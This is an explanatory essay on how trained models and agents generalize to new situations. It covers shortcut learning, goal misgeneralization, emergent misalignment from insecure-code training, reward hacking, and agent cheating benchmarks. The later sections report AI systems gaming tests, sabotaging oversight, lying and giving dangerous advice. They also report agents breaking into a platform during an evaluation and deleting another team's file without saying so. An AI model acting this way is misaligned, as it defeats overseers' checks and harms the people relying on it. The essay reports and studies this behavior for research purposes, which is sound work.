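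An unsuitable bias often leads to *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that works in the training data but is not the one its designers intended. Shortcuts appear even when the intended feature would be enough by itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces this in simple classifiers to two kinds of imbalance, one geometric and one statistical, that a misleading correlation creates in the data.

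Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels using two features, the animal's shape and the background. Each feature is 1 if it suggests a cow and −1 if it suggests a camel. In the training photographs, shape is always right. The background is right 95 percent of the time, because most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers "cow" if the total is positive.

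Gradient-based training increases the weight of any feature that correlates with the right answer. With a standard error function, weights that start at zero and a step size of 1, the first step gives a cow-or-camel classifier a weight of 0.50 on shape and 0.45 on background. The classifier now gets every training photograph right, including those of cows on sand, which score 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. But if a cow on sand is half hidden, so that its shape feature is only 0.5, the score is 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20 and the classifier labels it a camel. With more training, the weight on background levels off near 1.5, while the weight on shape keeps growing at a slowing rate. A classifier that used only shape would also have gotten every training photograph right, and it would have recognized the half-hidden cow.

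Chance can also affect how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch, then trained each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models got between 96.0 and 96.5 percent of ordinary cases right. They also measured how strongly each model linked professions with men or women, and compared this with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This difference could matter to an employer using one of these models to process job applications.

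A similar ambiguity in trained agents can lead to goal misgeneralization, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that minimizing training error cannot guarantee good performance on data that differ from the training data, and that designers have to supply more information about the task.

### When accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it

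Ordinary test scores often predict accuracy in a changed setting much better than these examples suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on data from a changed setting. After a rescaling that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line.

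Statisticians measure such a fit by *R*², which is 1 if all the points are on the line. It was 0.996 for a new collection of ImageNet-style photographs and 0.98 for satellite images taken in later years. Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but the size of the drop was predictable from the ordinary score. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues would have allowed far more variation.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They treat each image as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the shift as moving all the points in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to whatever a model relies on, so the movement hardly affects any of the models. If the shift also makes the images noisier, it lowers all the models' accuracy in a regular way. This explanation holds only if the direction is unrelated to the models. In a mathematical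 model that D'Amour and colleagues analyzed, a small shift aimed at one network's weaknesses tripled that network's error and barely affected other networks with the same test score.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from which models the researchers compared. Miller and colleagues used models with very different ordinary scores, whereas the BERT copies were all within 1.2 points of each other. A line can fit well over a wide range of scores even if models with nearly the same score differ somewhat. But some shifts break the pattern altogether. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumors in tissue samples. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent.

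The researchers needed labeled examples from the new setting to find out whether a particular shift follows the line. Without such examples, a forecaster has to judge whether the shift resembles earlier ones that followed it. Resemblance is reasonable evidence, similar in kind to Friedman's record of successful predictions. The evidence comes from experience with many shifts, not from the model's success on its training distribution.

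A strong overall correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from another. Overall, models that were more accurate on X-rays from the training systems were also more accurate on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a group of 55,000 of the new X-rays, more than three quarters of the total, these same models tended to do worse than the others, with a correlation of −0.60.

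A negative correlation on most of the X-rays is compatible with higher overall accuracy, because a correlation does not measure the size of a loss. If a better model loses one point of accuracy on 77 percent of the X-rays and gains ten points on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points. Searching through enough subsets can also turn up a negative correlation by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one set of models and checked it with others. The size of the affected subset varied greatly between tests. In a test on sketches of objects, the largest subset with a negative correlation contained only 6 percent of the images.

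Examining a model's internals may help predict failures that test scores miss. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes networks that scored between 88 and 95 percent on ordinary images. Researchers then tested how useful the networks' learned features were for recognizing entirely new kinds of object. The usual performance measures predicted this only weakly, but some measures of how the networks arranged images internally predicted failures well.

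### Large models

Experiments like these are harder to interpret with today's large language models, because outsiders rarely know exactly what the training data contained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a test resembles its training data, but then fail when its users' goals or tools change.

Developers cannot avoid one kind of shift, the passage of time, because no model can train on text that hasn't been written yet. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares language models trained on text from different years. In all three collections of text, models did best on text from years close to those of their training text and steadily worse as the gap grew. The decline was steeper when the test text was newer than the training text, which is the case for every model in use.

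*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested how reliably 18 leading models and their cheaper versions answer easy questions. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The exam's 544 questions come in families of four, each made up of an original question and close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

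The models differed much more on the stricter measure. In a group of 12 models from three companies, every model got at least one right answer in 98.5 percent or more of the families, but the share of families in which a model was consistently right ranged from 19 to 92 percent. A company that needed the same simple task done correctly thousands of times a day would learn little from the first figure.

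The lower scores come partly from randomness in how language models usually choose their words, which can lead them to give different answers to the same question. A model with a 97 percent chance of success on each independent try would get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time, even if the question never changed. The 86 percent therefore reflects both inconsistency between tries and sensitivity to small changes in the question.

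The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had gotten it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. To isolate the effect of changing a question, researchers could compare four tries at one question with one try at each of its four versions. If models did equally well both ways, changing the question would add no inconsistency beyond what already occurs between tries.

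## Trained agents that stay capable but pursue a different goal

An agent that acts over many steps can fail in more ways than an image classifier, which can only mislabel an unfamiliar photograph. In a new situation, the agent may lose competence and get stuck or wander about. It may also navigate as skillfully as before but go to the wrong place. Researchers call this second failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays capable but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded.

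A trained agent can pursue a different goal even if its designers rewarded exactly the right thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes this problem from *goal misspecification*, in which developers or users give a system a goal that is a poor substitute for the one they intend.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents that stay capable but pursue a different goal, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. One agent played CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10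 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them.

During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. In tests after training, the coin lay in a random accessible place in each level. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

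In the training levels, going to the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the agent learned whichever was easier. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than would an agent that could not see coins and only bumped into them on its way.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When this was done in just 2 percent of levels, agents were far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped further. At 2 percent, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2 percent of its possible reward in training, so a small selection pressure was enough to change the result.

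In another game, the agent collects keys, each of which can open one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that picked up every key it could find did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

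### Following the wrong partner

Designers built these two tests to produce the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that turned up in an agent other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes every game. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses some for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow that partner.

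When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing reward. The agent observes its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have ended near zero. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map, which did little harm to its score.

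Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples do not show how often it happens. Collections of evolutionary mismatches have the same limitation.

### Training on the worst cases

Since 2022, researchers have worked out more precisely how common the situations that distinguish the intended goal from a different one must be in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) covers a simulated mouse that earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 percent of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to that corner averages at least 0.99 points, within 0.01 of the best possible average. Real training stops short of perfection, and if it can stop anywhere in that range, it may well produce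 the corner-seeking mouse. The most this mouse can lose on average is again frequency times payoff, here 1 percent of mazes times 1 point, and the researchers prove a general version of this result.

One proposal is to train for low *regret* instead, the gap between what the agent earned in a maze and what the best possible agent would have earned there. A second program, called the adversary, looks for the mazes where regret is highest and gives the agent more of those. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when the cheese is anywhere else the mouse can reach. An ideal adversary would therefore show it only mazes with reachable cheese outside the corner until it learned to go to the cheese. Choosing the mazes with the lowest scores would not work as well, because many of them might be impossible to solve, and even a perfect mouse would score zero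 in those.

In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum also comes within 0.01 of the best average for any mixture of mazes the adversary could have chosen. Current methods fall short of this. With ordinary training, the mouse reliably learned to seek the cheese only when about 10 percent of the mazes had it away from the corner. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 percent was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent in the corner maze. The best of them also edited mazes and calculated exactly how well a perfect mouse would do. It succeeded in all three games at every share above zero tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

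That exact calculation is rarely available outside simple games. Without it, the researchers estimated the best possible score in a maze from the best score the agent had achieved there. This worked badly for a version of the keys-and-chests game, where an agent seldom opens many chests by chance. The estimates made the important mazes look unrewarding, and the method that edited mazes did worse than ordinary training.

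Regret-based training also requires a generator that can produce the situations that reveal the different goal, and a reward that is correct in them. It thus brings those situations into the selecting environment. This is easy for a mouse in a grid, but nobody can generate everything that an agent with internet access might encounter.

### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

Researchers can instead study which behavior a learning method tends to produce when the reward is consistent with more than one. Langosco and colleagues trained one maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, favoring color over shape. In similar mazes, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than color, as they report in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each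 agent did what its designers had rewarded, but the reward did not specify whether color or shape should count.

Brown and Young trained 108 agents, some to reach one object, such as a red cross, and others to reach one object in a first stage of training and another in a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between the objects in such pairs, but they mostly did. When the researchers gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

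In their explanation, an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a certain level. Suppose that level is 4, all values start at zero and the agent learns all features equally fast. Training on red crosses gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If training then switches to red rings, the total for a red ring is already 2, so red and ring gain only 1 each.

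| Feature | After training on red crosses | After further training on red rings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 |

A red cross is now worth 5 and a red ring 4. In this simplified version of the model, the agent would choose the cross over the ring about 73 percent of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only rings.

The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for the agent confusing features with each other. It has 57 adjustable parameters for an enlarged set of 298 agents, and it predicted their choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also worked for agents trained in two stages.

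This is evidence that behavior in novel situations can be predictable. But Brown and Young fitted their model to choices that agents had made in such situations. They could not have learned from the reward records alone that shape matters more than color. They also used one type of network in one kind of maze and trained one agent for each training history, so their numbers may not apply elsewhere.

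### Language models that learned to write insecure code

Researchers can test how training a language model on one narrow task changes its answers about everything else. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on requests for computer code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests, each with an answer containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

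The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 percent of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, rising to 65 percent when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

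Models trained on secure code did not show the broad misconduct. Neither did models trained on the insecure code when the requests explained why the user needed it, such as for a computer security class. The insecure code was the same with and without these explanations, so the code alone cannot explain the difference in behavior.

The training examples contained bad conduct, so this isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. But it raises the same problem of what else a model will do after learning to do well on them. A model could have fitted the data by writing insecure code without changing its behavior in any other way.

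Wang and colleagues attribute the broader change to characters the model learned about from its original training text. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and found one that was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. On this account, training on insecure code makes the model more likely to act like a villainous character, because such a character would write insecure code, and the model also adopts the character's other habits.

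*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a related proposal that general misconduct is a more stable solution for the network than misconduct confined to one task, and that it fits the training data better. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still unclear which explanation is correct, because researchers have supported each one with different models and data.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether good examples would remove the problem. They either mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations during training, or trained on the code first and then on the conversations. They asked the same open-ended questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

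| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | close to zero | 0.41% |

A model that misbehaved everywhere would have fitted the conversations in the mixed data badly, but one that misbehaved only when a prompt looked like a coding task, whatever the subject, would have fitted both kinds of example. A developer who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that the mixture had worked. Training on the conversations afterwards worked much better, though it left a small effect behind.

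The classroom examples were less harmless than they had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later model, on them, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When they worded the questions as class material, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

### Learning to exploit rewards

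Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many train models by rewarding them for passing automatic tests. A model may learn to pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported how learning to do this changed models' behavior in other situations. They used training environments similar to those Anthropic uses to train its products, and let the models reason in writing before answering.

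Dubiński and colleagues summarize the Anthropic team's results. Models that had learned to exploit rewards also became misaligned in other situations. The team then applied standard safety training, which used people's ratings of chat-like answers. The misconduct disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model had to carry out tasks.

Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, reduced the misconduct elsewhere by 75 to 90 percent. What a model learns from a rewarded action therefore depends on how the training presents the action, much as it did with the insecure code for a class.

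Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. The models showed no misconduct on the main set of questions, which were chat questions like the ones on which Anthropic's models looked good after safety training. But on other tests, the OpenAI models were more deceptive, made more false statements and sabotaged oversight more often. The studies suggest that learning to cheat can affect other behavior, but that chat questions are a poor way to detect this.

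### Good conduct in new situations

Selection does not inherently favor bad behavior in situations outside training, and good behavior can carry over too. In the clearest case, Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.5 percent of its answers to the general questions were misaligned. Its answers about crime and political power also improved, although the health advice did not cover those subjects.

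The repair was incomplete, because even after longer training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than one trained on secure code. Training on good conduct in one subject reduced the general misconduct more than the specific habit that had caused it.

GPT-4o behaved well before researchers trained it on the insecure code, so the health advice may have restored its earlier behavior without teaching it anything new. To test this, researchers could take a model never trained in good conduct, teach it to give honest health advice, and see whether it became more honest about other subjects, such as used cars. If it improved as quickly as the damaged GPT-4o did, restoring earlier behavior would not fully explain GPT-4o's recovery.

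Anthropic's safety training is a more ordinary example. Raters can judge only a sample of conversations, but the trained models behaved well across chat-like tests. The training carried over much less to tasks in which the models had to take actions.

In an older experiment, Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model, ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression like *j* + *o* − 6. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, which the examples had not included. But when given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. Asking before answering had been right in all ten examples, and it remained right for new expressions only if they contained an unknown.

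Researchers have found fewer cases of good conduct spreading than of misconduct spreading, but they have also looked harder for misconduct, so we can't tell from the published cases which is more common. A fair comparison would train copies of the same model on matched sets of good and bad examples about the same subject, then measure how far each set shifted behavior outside that subject.

### Cheating by current agents

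The experiments so far used games or models that researchers had deliberately altered. Evidence about the agents that companies run is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The independent evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

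In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of many models. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

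A company choosing an agent for similar work should take such differences seriously. But they are weaker evidence of how each model's training carries over to new situations, because the same scenario may be novel for one model and familiar to another. One developer may have trained its model on thousands of tasks involving shared files and penalized careless deletion, while another may have included no such tasks. If the first model does better, it may have learned a general respect for other people's files or only a habit that suits this kind of task. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on the exact questions, but they can still train on similar ones.

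Training also varies within a single company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two models may differ in size, data, rewards and safety training, and the test results cannot show which caused the gap. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations to try to trace misbehavior to particular training runs. Outside researchers could then compare a test scenario with what the model had practiced in training.

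The choice of tasks also matters. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Detection is also imperfect, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its cheating figures reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute measure of any model's behavior.

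### When "goal" adds something to the description

Shah and colleagues say an agent's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if the agent performs the corresponding task well there. This use of "goal" doesn't imply a desire or even an internal representation, although it is natural to say that the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the end of the level, or that the Hugging Face agents wanted to know how the scoring worked. The convention is reasonable, but it allows many descriptions of the same behavior, and those descriptions can lead to different predictions.

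Langosco and colleagues tested whether their CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been, or just moving right. They made the wall passable. An agent that sought the wall should have stayed there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where their agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The agent might only be following the rule "move right, and jump over whatever is in the way", rather than pursuing the goal of getting as far right as possible. It would behave the same way in either case whenever the route leads right. Researchers could test which is true by building levels where the only way to the far right end begins with a long detour to the left. An agent with the goal would take the detour, while one with only the rule would stay pressed against the barrier.

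An agent that fails to take the detour might still have the goal but lack the skill. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little further training. To test for skill by this definition, researchers could briefly train a copy of the agent on detours that lead to a visible coin. If the copy learned them almost at once, lack of skill probably would not explain the original agent's failure.

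The agents in mazes do better on this test. Langosco and colleagues trained one to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner in new mazes after they had moved the cheese. To get there, it often has to move away from the corner to get around a wall. An agent following the rule "go up and right" would get stuck, so "go to the corner" predicts its route better.

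Langosco and colleagues also proposed a mathematical test. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for a particular square with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device" that follows a fixed table of moves. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99 percent probability that an agent that went to the reward's old location was goal-directed. The probability was only 7 percent for an agent that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point.

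The answer depends on how probable the researchers consider each goal and each device before they see the path. If they gave a simple device like "always move right" a high starting probability, many straight paths would no longer count as evidence for a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these starting probabilities are generally hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their definition requires the agent to earn a low reward in the new situation but does not formally define "low".

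A single goal explains the behavior of the misaligned language models poorly. A model with the goal of harming people would have little reason to stop giving harmful answers when a question no longer asked for Python format. A collection of habits, some of which depend on the prompt's format, explains the results of Dubiński and colleagues more simply. The persona account is compatible with this, since a model can imitate the way a villain talks without pursuing any of the villain's goals.

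The Hugging Face agents are harder to classify. They may have looked for the scoring method because they expected it to help them score higher. Or training may have rewarded looking for such information so often that they now do it even when it doesn't help, as the maze agent collected keys it could not use. A test could give similar agents access to the scoring method after their scores were final. Agents that sought it only to score higher should ignore it, while agents with a habit of looking would probably still look. If agents ignored it, researchers would still have to find out whether they had worked out for themselves that it could no longer help or had learned in training when such information is useful.

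## When selection does support predictions about new situations

A good record in familiar situations can support a prediction about a novel one if something connects the two. The novel situation may combine parts that selection has already tested. An agent may have coped with so many changes that it must have learned how its environment works. Selection may have produced a planner, which can work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Or selection may continue after the change and remove whatever fails.

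### New combinations of familiar parts

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated insect-like creatures with four body parts, such as antennae and front wings. A creature's genes set its starting traits, and a network of interactions between genes turned these into an adult body. Both the starting traits and the network could mutate. Four traits controlled each part, so a part could take 16 forms, but every environment favored one of the same two forms for that part, such as a pair of wings or no wings.

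The researchers defined a family of eight environments, each favoring a different combination of parts. They let the creatures evolve in only three of these, switching between them at regular intervals. Afterwards they kept the network fixed, set the starting traits at random many times and recorded which bodies developed. If these included the bodies suited to the other five environments, evolution had captured something the whole family had in common.

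The results depended on how often the environment changed. Each run lasted 24 million generations.

| Generations between changes | Bodies that the evolved network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise body, which matched none of the three that selection had favored |
| 40,000 | All three favored bodies and, less often, three new ones from the family |
| 2 million | The bodies for the first two environments |
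| 4 million | The body for the first environment only |

No interval led to all eight bodies. At a moderate interval, the match with the whole family improved at first and then got worse, while the match with the three familiar environments kept improving. Machine-learning researchers call this *overfitting*, which means that a model fits the peculiarities of its examples and does worse on new cases as a result.

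Kouvaris and colleagues then made connections in the network reduce fitness, as they do in real organisms, which have to make the proteins through which genes regulate each other. When this penalty favored fewer connections, the network produced all eight bodies. A penalty that favored weaker connections helped much less, and so did adding random noise to what each environment favored.

A simplified calculation shows why the type of penalty on connections matters. Suppose selection strengthens the connection between two traits according to how consistently the environments favor them together. Two traits of the same wing go together in all three environments, so the strength of their connection is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. Wings and antennae happen to go together in two environments but not in the third, so the strength of their connection is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A penalty that favors fewer connections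 subtracts the same amount from each. If that amount is 0.5, the wing traits keep a connection of 0.5 and the accidental connection between wings and antennae disappears. A penalty that favors weaker connections shrinks them all in proportion. Halving them leaves 0.5 and 0.17, so the creatures still tend to grow wings and antennae together.

This process requires no foresight, because each connection reduces a creature's fitness in the present. But the penalty is an inductive bias, and it helped because the parts varied independently in this family of environments. If the five unseen environments had favored wings only on creatures with antennae, removing the connection between wings and antennae would have discarded useful information. The researchers also had to tune the penalty. When they set it too high, the network captured nothing about any environment.

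Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, had earlier found that simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules adapted quickly to new goals that recombined old subgoals. In all these simulations the researchers knew what the parts were because they had designed them, but a forecaster who studies real firms or animals has to guess. Suppose a lunch cart has traded on wet days and on paydays, but never on a wet payday. If its owner has separate adjustments for rain and for payday, applying both will probably give a sensible number. This method will fail if rain and payday interact, for example because people who have just been paid go to a restaurant when it rains.

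### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Some agents have already coped with many kinds of change. Mathematicians have tried to work out what such an agent must have learned if its regret is low, meaning it does almost as well on average as the best possible agent.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate *causal model* of that environment. A causal model describes which things influence which others, and how strongly. It allows predictions about the effects of interventions, which correlations alone often do not.

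Suppose a lunch cart operates in a square that is usually quiet when the nearest subway exit is closed. The closure may keep customers away, or the city may close the exit on holidays, when the offices are empty anyway. The owner's sales records could look the same either way. But if the city closes the exit for repairs on an ordinary Tuesday, the owner should make few sandwiches in the first case and many in the second.

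We can find out which of these the owner's decisions reflect without asking about subways at all. Say that a large batch of sandwiches earns $60 more than a small one on a busy day and $40 less on a quiet day. Let *p* be the probability that the square is busy if the city closes the exit. We tell the owner that the city will draw lots tomorrow. With probability *q* it will close the exit, and otherwise it will hold a street fair that is certain to fill the square. The owner must choose a batch before the draw. On average, the large batch earns more than the small one by

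*q* × [60*p* − 40(1 − *p*)] + (1 − *q*) × 60

When *q* is near zero, the fair is almost certain and the large batch is better. We repeat the question with increasing values of *q*. An owner with no regret switches to the small batch when the expression reaches zero, at *q* = 0.6/(1 − *p*). If the switch comes at *q* = 0.75, *p* must be 0.2. If the owner never switches, *p* is at least 0.4, and we can find its value by replacing the fair with an event that empties the square. We find the probability of a busy square on days when the exit is open by asking similar questions about those days. If the two probabilities differ, closing the exit affects the crowd.

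We can estimate *p* less precisely if the owner's decisions involve some regret. If we allow up to $4 of regret in each decision, the owner could switch anywhere between *q* = 0.70 and *q* = 0.80, and our estimate of *p* would fall between 14 and 25 percent. Richens and Everitt extended this method to any number of variables and showed that, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it.

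The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. Classifying X-rays meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent has low regret under every change that sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and under random mixtures of such changes.
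- The variables include every common cause, and we know how the payoff depends on them.

The theorem also allows for rare exceptions in which the numbers balance so exactly that a variable never affects the best decision. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent receives a description of each change, to make its task easier. Their conclusion also applies to an agent that can cope without this description, because it could also cope with it. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions affect its later payoffs.

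The theorem assumes adaptability and derives knowledge from it, so we cannot use it to show that the survivors of one environment will adapt to another. It gives a reason to doubt that they will. If the sales records fit both explanations of the quiet days, no way of learning from those records alone can guarantee low regret when the city closes the exit for repairs. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, unless it relies on further assumptions.

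The theorem helps a forecaster more when an agent has already passed a wide range of tests. With the causal model, we can calculate good decisions for more complicated changes, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. But we can recover the whole model only if the agent has handled changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to have learned only part of the model.

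### Many goals in one environment

A second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or an either-or choice between such sequences. An agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if its chance of reaching each goal is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

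Richens and colleagues assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from every other. The agent observes the state fully and does not choose at random, and the probabilities never change. They then prove that anyone who can query the agent with different goals can estimate each probability *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 80 percent of pushes. Before pushing it ten times, the robot can either press a left button and try to have the door open at most *r* times, or press a right button and try to have it open more than *r* times. The door opens more than seven times with a probability of 68 percent and more than eight times with a probability of 38 percent. A perfect robot therefore presses the right button when *r* is 7 or less and the left button when *r* is 8 or more.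 From the value of *r* at which the robot switches buttons alone, we can conclude that the door opens on between 74 and 84 percent of pushes. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would narrow to between 79.4 and 80.4 percent.

The robot might contain no table of probabilities, but its choices carry the same information as one. Longer goals require more precise information. Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that only has to reach a good state on its next move needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the probabilities.

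The guarantee is weak for rare events too. If an action has a bad side effect one time in 1,000, the formula allows an error of 0.45 percentage points for *n* = 101, even with a failure rate of zero. That is more than four times the actual probability of 0.1 percent, so the guarantee is compatible with an agent that acts as if the side effect never happens. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that have limited horizons or sometimes fail need not learn about unlikely events.

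Requiring a low failure rate on every goal is also very demanding. An agent that does each of 100 steps 99 percent as reliably as the best possible agent will complete the whole sequence only 37 percent as often. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent that considers only its current state and goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100 percent on some sufficiently long goal. They propose checking an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as what happens when it submits a checkout form. Their procedure compares the agent's choices with the transition's true probability, which the tester must already know. It can therefore confirm that an agent understands a step people have measured, but not a step nobody has tried.

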